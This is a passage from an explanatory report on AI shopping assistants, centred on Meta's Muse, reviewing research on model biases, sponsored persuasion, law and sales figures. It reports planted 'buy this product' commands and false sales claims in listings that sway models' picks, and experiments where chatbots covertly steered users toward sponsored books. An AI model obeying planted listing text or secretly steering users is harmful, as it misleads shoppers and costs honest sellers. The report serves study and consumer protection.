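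A product's position strongly affected how often the models chose it, even though position was unrelated to merit. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner produced only half that increase. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price increase of about 17 percent.

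Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with plain text lists because an agent that searches a catalog may never see a page with rows. Position still affected the models' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favored the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the effect. Telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the Overall Pick label, but some of the position effect remained.

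These results offer limited reassurance on Bloomberg's question about advertisers. All three models penalized sponsored products when position stayed the same, but advertisers usually pay for a better position. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gain from a place in the top row would easily outweigh the loss from the label. The penalty also requires the model to see the label, so it would not apply if a company moved an advertiser's jacket up the list and removed the label before the model read it.

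Sellers can also influence a model by rewriting their product descriptions. In another part of the study, an AI assistant used data on how often the agent bought each product to rewrite one seller's description so that it would appeal to the agent, without inventing any features. The seller's share of sales rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The rewrite made no clear difference in three-quarters of the cases, but one mousepad gained almost 22 points with GPT-4.1. Merchants who upload listings to Meta's catalog therefore have a reason to try this.

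The three models date from 2025. The team's poster for a revised version lists GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The revised study found that agents had improved on simple tasks with one clearly best product, but position effects remained strong and differed between providers and versions. It also found that a model update could drastically change which products sold. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a separate imitation shop and found that they, too, shifted agents' decisions substantially.

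The effect of brand is harder to isolate, because famous brands usually have more and better reviews. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) addresses part of the problem by using the same imaginary customer for every request, a 25-year-old male programmer with oily skin. The model either ranks ten products for him or picks one. The study reports a bias toward established brands. If Muse Spark has a similar bias, it would add to the effect of Muse's instruction to put well-known merchants first.

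### Misleading claims

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a test to measure how often a trick leads a model to a worse product. The imitation shop experiment couldn't measure this because no choice in it was strictly wrong. The researchers gave a model a shopping request and five products. One product met every condition, and the others each missed exactly one. The model first chose from the honest descriptions, then chose again after the researchers added a misleading cue to one of the worse products.

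They used 200 shopping requests and averaged three runs. The table shows how often each model chose the right product before and after.

| Cue added to a worse product | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of very high sales | 86.5 → 62.5% | 84.0 → 55.5% | 86.0 → 66.5% | 89.5 → 71.0% |
| Invented prestigious brand | 86.5 → 76.5% | 93.5 → 84.5% | 86.0 → 77.5% | 89.5 → 84.0% |
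| Flash sale or low stock | 86.5 → 84.0% | 72.0 → 72.5% | 86.0 → 68.0% | 89.5 → 90.0% |
| Command to buy this product | 86.5 → 40.5% | 92.5 → 97.0% | 86.0 → 77.5% | 89.5 → 88.0% |

The claim of high sales did the most consistent damage, lowering every model's score by at least 18 points. The claim was false and the product failed a condition the shopper had stated, though it is reasonable to consider real sales figures, since a popular jacket is less likely to be a bad one. The command worked very well on Gemini 2.5 Pro but not at all on Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that developers can train a model to resist crude tricks, although the newer Gemini was no better at resisting the sales claim.

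Small differences in the table probably mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the honest descriptions varies from 72 to 93.5 percent between rows, a wider gap than many of the effects. Position mattered far less than in the imitation shop. Moving a worse product to the start or end of the list changed accuracy by no more than three points, probably because one product was clearly right and a model that checked the conditions could choose it without relying on the order of the list.

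A follow-up on job applications supports this explanation. An inserted command cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 85 to 61.5 percent when the best candidate beat the others by one criterion out of three, but accuracy stayed at 99 percent when the margin was two criteria. Misleading cues therefore seem to matter mainly in close decisions. A shopper may lose little when a model picks the second-best of two similar jackets, but the company that makes the better one loses the sale. Across millions of requests, those lost sales add up to a lot of money.

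Warnings help somewhat. When Tang and colleagues added an instruction to watch for bias and judge products on quality, GPT-4o lost 8.5 points because of the sales claim instead of 19.5. Meta could add a similar warning to Muse's instructions. The shopping rules that Profound obtained include an instruction to check quality and price, which might have some of the same effect.

### The shopper's gender and profile

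Bloomberg suspected that Meta AI inferred its reporter's gender from a name and then chose jackets to match. Researchers have mostly studied the second step, in which the model already has information about who the shopper is.

*Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares the products that a model suggests to people of different genders and races. The model suggested more products related to beauty and the home to women, and more related to fitness and work to men. To measure the differences, the researchers trained a simple program to identify which group the suggestions were for. It was right 98 percent of the time for race and 70 percent for gender, though the gender result varied widely.

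The lower figure suggests that gender changed the suggestions less reliably than race did. But the program worked from the words in the answers, so some of its success may come from how products were described rather than which products were suggested. It could tell two people apart even if a model suggested the same backpack to both but described it differently. Suggestions for nonbinary people, for example, often contained the words "inclusive" and "genderneutral".

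*The LLM Wears Prada* (2025) asked models to guess shoppers' gender from their purchase histories and explain each guess. The models relied on stereotypes and applied them inconsistently. Gemma 3, a Google model, misidentified one man as a woman, noting that anyone can enjoy cooking, so his kitchen items didn't count against the guess. With another man, it treated drinking cups as a sign that the shopper was female.

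None of these studies tests whether a model infers gender from a name, so they can't confirm what Bloomberg suspected. They do make it plausible that if a model guessed a user's gender, the guess would change which products it recommended.

A shopper's profile can also affect which brands appear. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) examines chatbots that search for information before they answer, and treats the profile as ordinary background information that a shopping tool might have. The effect depended partly on how prominent a brand was. The paper also describes earlier research in which a chatbot recommended different universities and neighborhoods to people with different identities and gave explanations that obscured the reason. If shopping tools behave the same way, the bullet points beside a recommended jacket would be unlikely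 to reveal that the tool had guessed the shopper's gender.

### From a model to Meta's product

Hardly any of this research covers a Meta model. ShoppingComp and CARTBench include none. Tang and colleagues tested Llama-8B-Instruct, a small model from the family Meta developed before Muse Spark, so their results are very weak evidence about the model Meta AI uses now. Profound's October experiment did test Muse Spark 1.3, but it measured how much the lists of recommendations overlapped, not whether the products met the request.

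A good score for Muse Spark would be only limited evidence about Meta's shopping tool, because a shopping tool includes much more than its model. In *RecoAtlas* (2026), Aouali, Vasile and colleagues at Criteo, an advertising technology company, measured how much the search tools contribute. They looked for groups of three to seven products that the same customer had rated highly on Amazon within a week, wrote a request that each group would satisfy, and asked a model to find those exact products.

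On 1,960 requests about musical instruments, a model from the Qwen family recovered 0.88 percent of the products with no search tools and only a sample of the catalog to read. A simple program that used the search tools without a language model recovered 4.42 percent. With the tools, the model recovered 11.61 percent, about 13 times its score without them. The percentages are low because only an exact match counts, even though a beginner's guitar from another maker might have been just as good. The comparison still holds, since the model was the same with and without the tools. Tou and colleagues found a similar pattern on the open web, where models without search tools found only 1 to 3 percent of the correct products.

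Meta's tools could therefore do better or worse than Muse Spark does in a test. A good catalog search would supply accurate prices and sizes, and current models meet almost all of a shopper's conditions when they have roughly that kind of information. A poor search would leave out the best jacket before the model had read anything. The models in the imitation shop favored low-priced products, but Muse's instructions remove unusually cheap ones first, so that preference may never affect the results.

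The order of the catalog results may matter most. In Moore and Moore's logs, Muse took up to 50 products at a time from Meta's catalog, and Meta's search ranks them. If Muse Spark favors items near the top of a list, as the models in the imitation shop did, that order would influence what people buy, even if the instructions don't mention advertising and no product is labeled as sponsored. Meta could easily test for this by shuffling the 50 products before the model reads them and checking whether its picks change.

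## Experiments with human shoppers

Meta AI's shopping mode picks the products for its carousel, but a person makes the final choice. How far a company could steer that choice depends on how people respond to the order of the cards and the reasons written on them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments that tested both influences on 2,012 American e-book readers. Putting sponsored books first in a carousel had only a small effect. When the chatbot also described those books more attractively than the others, three in five people chose one of them.

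### How the e-book experiments worked

Each participant browsed a catalog of 5,495 Kindle books, priced from about $3 to $10, and chose one to receive. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, though no publisher had paid. They picked these books at random, so the sponsored books were no better than the others on average. If promotion made no difference, about 20 percent of participants would choose a sponsored book.

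About 400 people took part in each of five conditions:

- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot found five books per search and showed them in a carousel, with the sponsored one first. Every card had the book's original catalog description.
- **Active persuasion:** the chatbot also wrote a reason for each book. Its instructions were to push people strongly toward the sponsored one and never mention the sponsorship.
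- **Labeled persuasion:** the chatbot pushed just as hard, but the researchers warned participants that it would promote some books, and those books had a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had to persuade people subtly enough to avoid suspicion.

In the chat conditions, each person talked to one of five models, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The researchers preregistered both experiments by recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance.

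| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book instead of $1 | Kept it after learning about the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labeled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

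### Order and words

The result for search placement is so close to the 20 percent baseline that chance could explain the difference. Chat placement beat the baseline, but it did not beat search placement by a statistically significant margin. All three persuasion conditions easily beat both placement conditions. Concealing the persuasion made it significantly weaker, but the label and warning did not.

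Out of 1,000 shoppers, 200 would choose a sponsored book by chance. Going by these results, putting that book first in the carousel would add 68, and active persuasion would add 412. The chatbot's words had a much larger effect than the order of the cards, though a publisher would still pay for the third more sales that first place would bring.

A company's control over the carousel could still be harmful. Salvi and colleagues always included a sponsored book among the five, so they measured the value of a better position but not the value of being included. The carousel was also short enough for people to look at every cover easily, whereas the models that shopped alone in the imitation shop strongly tended to choose products in certain positions.

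All five models were persuasive. The share of people who chose a sponsored book under active persuasion ranged from 48 percent with GPT-5.2 to 68 percent with Claude Opus 4.5. However, only about 80 people used each model, and the differences between models were not significant.

To see how the chatbots promoted sponsored books, the researchers had other AI models label the persuasive techniques in each book description. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book in glowing terms and often tied it to what the reader had said they liked. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books, which often included a caveat or gave the reader no reason to be interested. Outright false claims were rare.

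Caveats and flat descriptions of the other books were better predictors of a sponsored choice than any kind of praise. This is only a correlation, because the models decided when to use each technique, and some readers may have prompted more caveats and also been easier to persuade. If the pattern is causal, this kind of steering would be hard to catch, because a chatbot could truthfully warn that one jacket runs small and another dries slowly while leaving out the drawbacks of the jacket it is promoting.

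### Where Meta's carousel fits

Meta's March test showed a carousel with short written reasons, which falls between chat placement and active persuasion. The reasons resemble active persuasion, but there is no evidence that Meta instructs its model to favor sponsors. Meta declined to discuss commissions or advertisers, and the shopping instructions that Profound obtained for Muse don't mention advertising.

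None of the five conditions included written reasons without an instruction to promote sponsored books, so the experiments can't show how much reasons written with no sales goal would shift people's choices. Salvi and colleagues report that sponsored and other books were described in nearly identical language in chat placement, and conclude that models describe products evenly when they have no persuasive objective. But the prompt in that condition told the model not to write descriptions for the cards. If the comparison used the catalog text, random assignment alone would have made the two groups of descriptions look alike.

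A model could also favor some products without being told to. If it tends to write more warmly about famous brands, the reasons it gives could steer people toward them even though nobody has paid. The 61 percent figure is best read as an estimate of what a company could do if it told its model to sell, and it applies only to books.

### How much people cared about the books

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. About two-thirds took the dollar, so most didn't want their book very much. In a pilot, people nearly always took the cash when the researchers offered two dollars, although the average book in the catalog cost $7.40.

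The share who kept the book did not differ significantly between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot genuinely convinced people. The result is evidence against people giving in and immediately regretting it, but turning down a dollar takes little conviction, and people who hardly care about a choice are probably easier to sway. Someone spending $150 on a jacket is more likely to read reviews first. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up online, which removed an obvious defense against persuasion.

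The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let everyone choose between the book and the dollar again. In the active persuasion condition, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, while five people switched the other way. The persuasion conditions each lost about 5 points, chat placement lost 3, and search placement lost about 1, which could be chance. Perhaps people already expect search results to contain promotions but hold a chatbot to a higher standard.

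Few people had noticed anything before then. Under active persuasion, 22 percent reported some bias, and they were usually right about which books the chatbot had favored. Salvi and colleagues combine noticing bias and identifying the favored books into a single detection score, which is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero. The score was 3 percent for search placement, 4 percent for chat placement, 18 percent for active persuasion, 35 percent with labels and 10 percent with concealment. The score with labels may understate what people knew, because the survey asked whether they had noticed "bias", and some may not use that word for a labeled promotion.

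Participants rated their overall experience higher with every version of the chatbot than with search. Search averaged 3.85 out of 5, while the chat placement and active persuasion versions both averaged 4.16. But chat users were no more confident than search users that the book suited them. A company that surveyed only satisfaction would see no difference between a neutral assistant and one that actively persuaded shoppers.

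The experiments were also limited to a single session and a single cheap product, and the instructions to persuade were blunt. A real company might persuade less aggressively to protect its reputation, which would weaken the effect. It could also match sponsored products to each shopper instead of picking them at random, which would probably strengthen the effect.

### Other experiments on steering

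*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect in an earlier experiment with two products. The researchers instructed a GPT-4 shopping assistant to steer people subtly toward one of the products without lying. About 36 percent of participants would have changed their choice if the assistant had promoted the other product. The steering still had a significant effect on the 61 percent of participants who noticed it. The purchases were hypothetical, so this is weaker evidence than the e-book study.

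Neither experiment shows that shoppers ended up worse off, because no book or product was objectively the wrong choice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) avoided this problem by having people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome did not weaken its influence. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people toward the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

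An investment choice is probably a harder test than a free e-book, because people have a clear reason to choose well. However, the funds in this experiment were virtual, and many people find funds confusing and may rely on advice more than they would when buying a jacket. Even so, the same chatbot can evidently help or harm people depending on which option it promotes.

People may also pay more when no product is sponsored. Zac and Gal ran a laboratory experiment with real purchases in *The price of advice*. According to ProMarket, chatbots directed shoppers to established brands with higher prices but not clearly better quality. If that holds more widely, banning paid recommendations would not make chatbot advice neutral.

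### Benefits to shoppers

The best evidence that shoppers benefit comes from a large online retailer. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven field experiments from 2023 and 2024. In one, about 44,600 customers who asked a question before buying reached either an AI chatbot or an automatic message that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3 percent. In two others, AI-written product descriptions and better interpretation of search queries each raised sales by roughly 2 to 3 percent.

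The chatbot's gain looks large partly because the alternative was no help. Higher sales are good for the retailer whether or not customers benefit. Three of the five authors worked for the company as employees or consultants during the project. Fang and colleagues found that return rates and customer ratings got no worse afterward. New and less active customers responded most, which fits the idea that the AI helped people who had trouble finding things.

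Stable return rates don't rule out steering. In the e-book experiments, people exposed to active persuasion were as likely to keep their book as anyone else. Fang and colleagues say their data cannot separate the effects of better information from those of more persuasive wording, and the retailer didn't let them read the chatbot's conversations.

*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) found that a chatbot with no sponsors could still make shopping worse. The researchers asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from about 4,000 on Ticketmaster, and gave them a chance to win a real ticket. Some participants had menus and a search box, some had only a chatbot, and some had both.

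People with only the chatbot searched for an average of 3.6 minutes, compared with 2.8 for those with menus. They also rated their satisfaction with the event they chose lower, at 5.3 out of 7 compared with 5.9. Having both tools worked about as well as having menus alone. The researchers also measured how much money people would accept instead of the ticket. On this measure, the chatbot did worse only for people with no particular type of event in mind. They valued their choice almost $16 less than similar people with menus. Newer models did no better than an older one.

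This contradicts the higher satisfaction in the e-book study. One possible reason is that chatbot users have to guess what is available, which a menu would show them. Chatbot users looked at fewer kinds of events and more often asked for things that weren't in the catalog, such as food events. Readers who already know which novels they like may need a menu less. Meta's shopping mode has let people filter Marketplace listings since May, which brings it closer to the combination that worked well for events.

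Allu and Kagan's results also suggest that order can matter more in a long list than in a five-card carousel. Of the people with only the chatbot, 63 percent chose one of the first ten events they saw, compared with 49 percent of those with menus. The researchers suspect that people tired of writing prompts and waiting for replies. But the chatbot listed the closest matches first, while the menu version listed events by date. Chatbot users therefore also had a better reason to choose from the top.

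An older experiment on choosing between cars, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), found many benefits of AI search. Ordinary search also did well, mostly because many web pages already compare pairs of cars. Chatbots may therefore help most with products that nobody has compared, although shoppers would find advice about those products hardest to check.

### What the law requires

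In the United States, the main rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long objected to ads that pass for independent information. In 2002 it sent search engines a letter telling them to distinguish paid results clearly from unpaid ones, and in 2015 it published a policy on ads that imitate other kinds of content. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that presents a jacket as its best pick because the seller paid it to should disclose the payment. But Werner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how Section 5 extends to shopping assistants, and they urged the FTC to issue a new letter like the one from 2002.

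The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more specific. It bans showing search results without disclosing paid advertising or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. A company that took a higher commission in return for a better position would have to say so. A standard commission might fall outside the ban, although it could still give the company a reason to favor shops that pay it over shops that don't.

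It is less clear whether a chatbot's suggestions count as search results. The European Commission moved some way toward treating them as such in August, when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to get this status, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The designation belongs to a different law, so it doesn't settle what the consumer directive means, but it weakens the argument that a list of jackets in ChatGPT has nothing to do with search.

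OpenAI has four months to comply, until about the end of the year (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026). It must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to online shoppers, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. The designation does not cover Meta AI, and Meta announced its shopping mode only for the United States, so American law matters more for that feature for now.

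The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulative techniques. Werner and colleagues read it as exempting advertising, but the passage they cite exempts only common commercial practices that comply with other laws. A covert sales pitch that broke the consumer directive might not qualify.

### What labels can and can't do

Disclosure rules rest on the idea that people discount advice once they know somebody paid for it. The experiments give little support to this idea when a chatbot does the selling. In the e-book study, labels and a warning lowered the share who chose a sponsored book from 61.2 to 55.5 percent. The true effect could be anything from a 15-point drop to a slight increase, and the researchers ran the labeled condition a few weeks after the unlabeled one. The study therefore doesn't show that labels do nothing, but even a 15-point drop would leave most of the persuasion in place.

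The fund experiment also found that disclosure made no difference, and people can miss a label. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 people, a chatbot worked personalized ads into its answers. About half the participants noticed no ads even when the answers came with a disclosure. The disclosure also made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that discloses clearly may therefore lose users' trust, which gives it a reason to make the label as inconspicuous as the law allows.

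None of this applies directly to ads kept separate from a neutral answer, as OpenAI promises for ChatGPT. Salvi and colleagues didn't test a label without also using persuasion. Separate ads are now common enough to test on their own. OpenAI expanded them to 31 European markets in August, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a finding that they appear in 10 to 14 percent of sessions with product questions.

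In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) studied a different remedy, letting people choose which recommendation system they use. Participants picked options with higher expected value when the system served only their interests. That is encouraging, but shoppers who can't tell that a chatbot is steering them may not know to switch.

Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, independently auditing a chatbot's instructions, and limiting the techniques it may use. Separation looks the most promising because it would remove the cause of the slanted descriptions. In their experiments, the model could single out the sponsored book only because the catalog data marked it as sponsored. Without that mark, a model couldn't describe a product more warmly for being sponsored. The company could still sell a place in the carousel, which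 a label can disclose much better than it can disclose a slanted description.

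## Surveys, usage and sales figures

Unlike participants in an experiment, who have to use the chatbot they are given, ordinary shoppers decide whether to take a chatbot's advice and whether to let an agent spend their money. So far, they use AI for advice far more often than they let it buy for them. More than half of Black Friday shoppers in 2026 used AI to help them choose, but AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*.

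Users in Meta's March test still paid on the merchant's own site, so they only had to trust the tool's advice. Muse users must also trust it at the checkout. A survey about one kind of trust is therefore poor evidence about the other.

### Trust in advice

*When AI Guides the Shopping Journey*, from the digital advertising trade body IAB, combines two studies from 2025. In one, 150 Americans who use AI recorded their screens and talked through more than 450 shopping sessions. In the other, IAB and the research firm Talk Shoppe surveyed 600 US consumers who either already shopped with AI or used it for other things and were open to shopping with it.

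In the recorded sessions, 46 percent of shoppers fully trusted the AI's recommendations, but 77 percent felt more confident about deciding with its help. The two results are compatible if people use a chatbot to shorten the list and then check what is left, which is largely what they did. They took an average of 1.6 steps online before using AI and 3.8 afterward, and 89 percent double-checked the AI's information elsewhere. Also, someone who likes a recommended jacket but wants to confirm the price might reasonably say they don't "fully" trust the recommendation.

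The study excludes people who avoid AI, so trust among all Americans is presumably lower than 46 percent. IAB writes for marketers and presents the extra checking as an opportunity for them, and it sometimes oversells the numbers. It reports that visits to retailers "nearly tripled" after people used AI, but the share of shoppers visiting them rose 2.5-fold, from 20 to 50 percent.

Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* has a broader sample and separate results for Meta AI, though it covers searching for information in general. The polling company Yonder surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,189 British adults online between September 10 and 14, 2025. Of these, 18 percent had ever used Meta AI to search, and 47 percent had used ChatGPT.

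Which? asked the users of each tool how much they trust "what it tells you". Among Meta AI's 742 users, 60 percent trusted it a fair amount or a lot, compared with between 70 and 72 percent for ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. A gap of 10 points is too large to be chance in samples of this size.

One possible explanation is that many people never chose Meta AI. Of its users, 26 percent started using it because it was the default in an app they already had. But 27 percent of Gemini's users gave the same reason, and Gemini's users trusted it about as much as ChatGPT's users trusted ChatGPT. Worse answers and distrust of Meta as a company may also be part of the explanation. Meta AI also came last in Which?'s expert test that month. The survey predates Muse Spark and shopping mode, so opinions may have changed.

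Only 30 percent of AI users in the survey thought the tools were independent or unbiased to a reasonable or great extent. This general suspicion may not protect people much, because someone who vaguely expects bias still has to work out which products the chatbot favors. In the e-book experiments, most participants failed to notice that a chatbot was promoting particular books.

### Trust with money

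People are much warier of letting AI buy things. Sataua cites a survey by Vogue Business, a fashion trade publication, in which only 31 percent of respondents would let an AI agent shop for them, even if it understood their taste and purchase history. Seventy-two percent would not share their card details.

Only 24 percent trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries, fewer than would outsource their shopping to an AI agent. The wording may explain the difference. The question about outsourcing describes an agent that knows the shopper well, whereas only 2 percent of respondents thought AI consistently understood their personal style. More than half had never used AI to shop for fashion or beauty, so many were guessing how they would feel.

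Fashion is also a hard case for an agent because many people enjoy choosing clothes, though they might let software reorder printer ink. However, IAB found similar reluctance across shopping in general. Among people who already shop with AI, 24 percent were interested in an agent that decides or buys for them, compared with 11 percent of those who don't yet shop with AI. About half of each group wanted summaries of reviews.

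The refusal to share card details may matter less for Muse than it seems, because Muse can pay through Link, which Meta says hides the real card number from the agent. Someone who told Vogue Business they wouldn't share their card details could still use Muse without contradicting that answer, if they trust Link and believe Meta.

Surveys that report enthusiasm for AI shopping mostly ask about advice. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) cites an Impact survey in which 69 percent of US consumers planned to use AI for holiday shopping. The most popular uses were finding deals, comparing prices and summarizing promotions. Others included getting product recommendations and checking what local shops had in stock. Meta's March tool could have served several of these purposes without a checkout.

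### Who uses Muse and what they buy

Six weeks after launching Muse, Meta said on its October 21 earnings call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the agent. It also said that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

Osmonbekov also writes that a quarter of these people use Muse daily. *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*, AlphaSense's summary of the call, makes the more careful claim that about 25 percent of those who set up Muse used it on a given day. Different people may use it on different days, so the share who use it every day could be far smaller.

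According to AlphaSense, more than 25 percent of weekly active users used Muse for shopping. Eastmoney, which published an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of the call, says these users carried out shopping-related tasks. The figure therefore probably includes people who asked Muse to compare products but bought nothing.

Eastmoney adds that the average of over $200 includes travel, and a few flights can raise it a lot. If nine people each spend $60 on household goods and a tenth person spends $1,500 on a holiday, the average is $204, though nobody spends close to that.

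None of this is enough to calculate total sales, the number of purchases multiplied by the average purchase. Meta's figures include neither the number of purchases nor the number of weekly users. As a partial substitute, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports from Meta's internal data that, a few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way.

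A quarter of 4 million is 1 million weekly shoppers. Sales would be $20 million a week if one in ten of them made a single $200 purchase, and $100 million if half of them did. Meta's figures are consistent with both. Zuckerberg also said Meta had to get Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week because volumes were higher than anyone expected, but he didn't say by how much.

Muse has grown since then. It reached 10 million downloads in the two countries in 35 days, according to PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Reaches 10 Million Downloads Faster Than ChatGPT* (2026). By November 29 it had passed 20 million, according to a J.P. Morgan figure shared by Meta's Alexandr Wang and reported in Faisal's *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (2026). Downloads are a rough measure of use, because some people abandon an app after a day and others use Muse on the web or in WhatsApp without downloading it.

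Better evidence on purchases comes from Forter, a fraud-prevention company that sees completed orders at the merchants it works for. Faisal reports that Muse placed 53 percent of the agent orders in Forter's network between November 22 and 28. The week before, Muse had 51 percent, Grok about 21 and ChatGPT about 18. The average agent order during Black Friday week was $229, compared with roughly $100 for a direct purchase. That average covers all agents, not only Muse, but it makes Meta's claim of over $200 more believable.

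Forter also found 115 times as many agent orders in Cyber Week as a year earlier, but the growth began from almost nothing and the total is still tiny. If Forter's share also applies to the orders in Manic's figure of one in 6,150, Muse placed about one in every 11,600 Black Friday orders.

### What the purchases are worth to Meta

On the October call, Zuckerberg said Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, Osmonbekov reported. This gives Meta a direct financial interest in these purchases. In April, Susan Li had said only that one could imagine commissions. The plan covers the agent, so Bloomberg's question about the March test remains unanswered.

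Zuckerberg said that Meta's apps bring in several hundred dollars a year per American user, and he expects Muse to bring in more because of the shopping already taking place. A 3 percent fee alone, for example, would bring in $300 a year only if a user spent $10,000, the equivalent of fifty $200 purchases. But according to Eastmoney, his comparison covers everything Meta earns from Muse users across its apps, so fees would not have to supply the whole amount.

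A percentage fee would also give Meta a reason to prefer expensive products, which conflicts with Muse's first shopping instruction, to save the user money. A flat fee per order would avoid this problem, but Meta would still have a reason to prefer that the user buy something rather than nothing.

### Shopping in ChatGPT and Meta AI

One estimate for 2025 is that people sought recommendations for products or services in about 2 percent of ChatGPT conversations, which is still a lot of shopping advice for a service that large. This figure is hard to compare with the quarter of weekly users who shop with Muse, because one counts conversations and the other counts people. Someone who has fifty conversations with a chatbot in a week, one of them about a jacket, is a shopper by Meta's measure, even though shopping makes up only 2 percent of their conversations.

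None of these figures shows how many people used Meta's March test. According to Eastmoney, Zuckerberg said in October that the time each user spends with Meta AI had doubled since Meta's new models began arriving in April. That figure covers every use of the chatbot, and more time isn't always a good sign. In the Ticketmaster experiment, people who had only a chatbot searched for longer than people with menus and were less satisfied.

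### Visits from chatbots to shops

Retailers can see when a visitor arrives through a link in an AI tool. Adobe, whose software many of them use to analyze their websites, publishes totals based on more than a trillion visits to US retail sites. GeekRadar's *Visits from AI tools to US shops more than doubled* (2026) reports that visits from AI tools more than doubled in November 2026, ahead of Black Friday, compared with a year earlier. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), published on December 1, gives the annual rise as 91 percent.

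Sataua cites a Reuters figure of 693.4 percent for the increase in the 2025 holiday season. Percentage growth seems to have slowed sharply since then, but AI tools added about as many visits in 2026 as in 2025. If they sent 100 visits in 2024, they sent about 793 in 2025 and 1,515 in 2026, increases of 693 and 722. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figure covers a whole season and the 2026 figure may not.

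A growth rate doesn't show what share of visits comes from AI. According to Faisal, the consulting firm Bain put AI agents at less than 1 percent of traffic to retailers' sites, but an agent visiting a site is different from a person who clicks a chatbot's link.

Adobe has also measured what visitors do once they arrive. The table shows its results for September 2026, as given in *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026). The conversion rate is the share of visits that end in a purchase.

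| Measure | Visitors from AI tools compared with other visitors |
|---|---|
| Conversion rate | 90% higher |
| Revenue per visit | 83% higher |
| Rate of adding products to the basket | 53% higher |
| Time on the site | 73% more |
| Pages per visit | 25% more |

Revenue per visit is the conversion rate multiplied by the average order value. Since revenue per visit rose slightly less than conversion, the average order from AI visitors must have been about 4 percent smaller (1.83 / 1.90 = 0.96). Retailers earn more per visit from these visitors only because more of them buy. The large orders in Forter's data are a separate case because an agent placed them.

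The comparison group is everyone who arrived any other way, including people who searched for a product and people who idly tapped an ad. A comparison with search alone would be more useful, because someone who types "waterproof puffer jacket" into Google has probably also thought about buying one. Adobe's September figures don't separate out search visitors, so they can't show that chatbots send shops better customers than search engines do.

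GeekRadar warns that people easily confuse Adobe's counts of visits with its purchase rates. Multiplying November's doubled traffic by September's conversion rate could overstate sales, because the extra November visitors may have been less ready to buy than the September ones, which would have lowered the conversion rate.

### Why these visitors buy more

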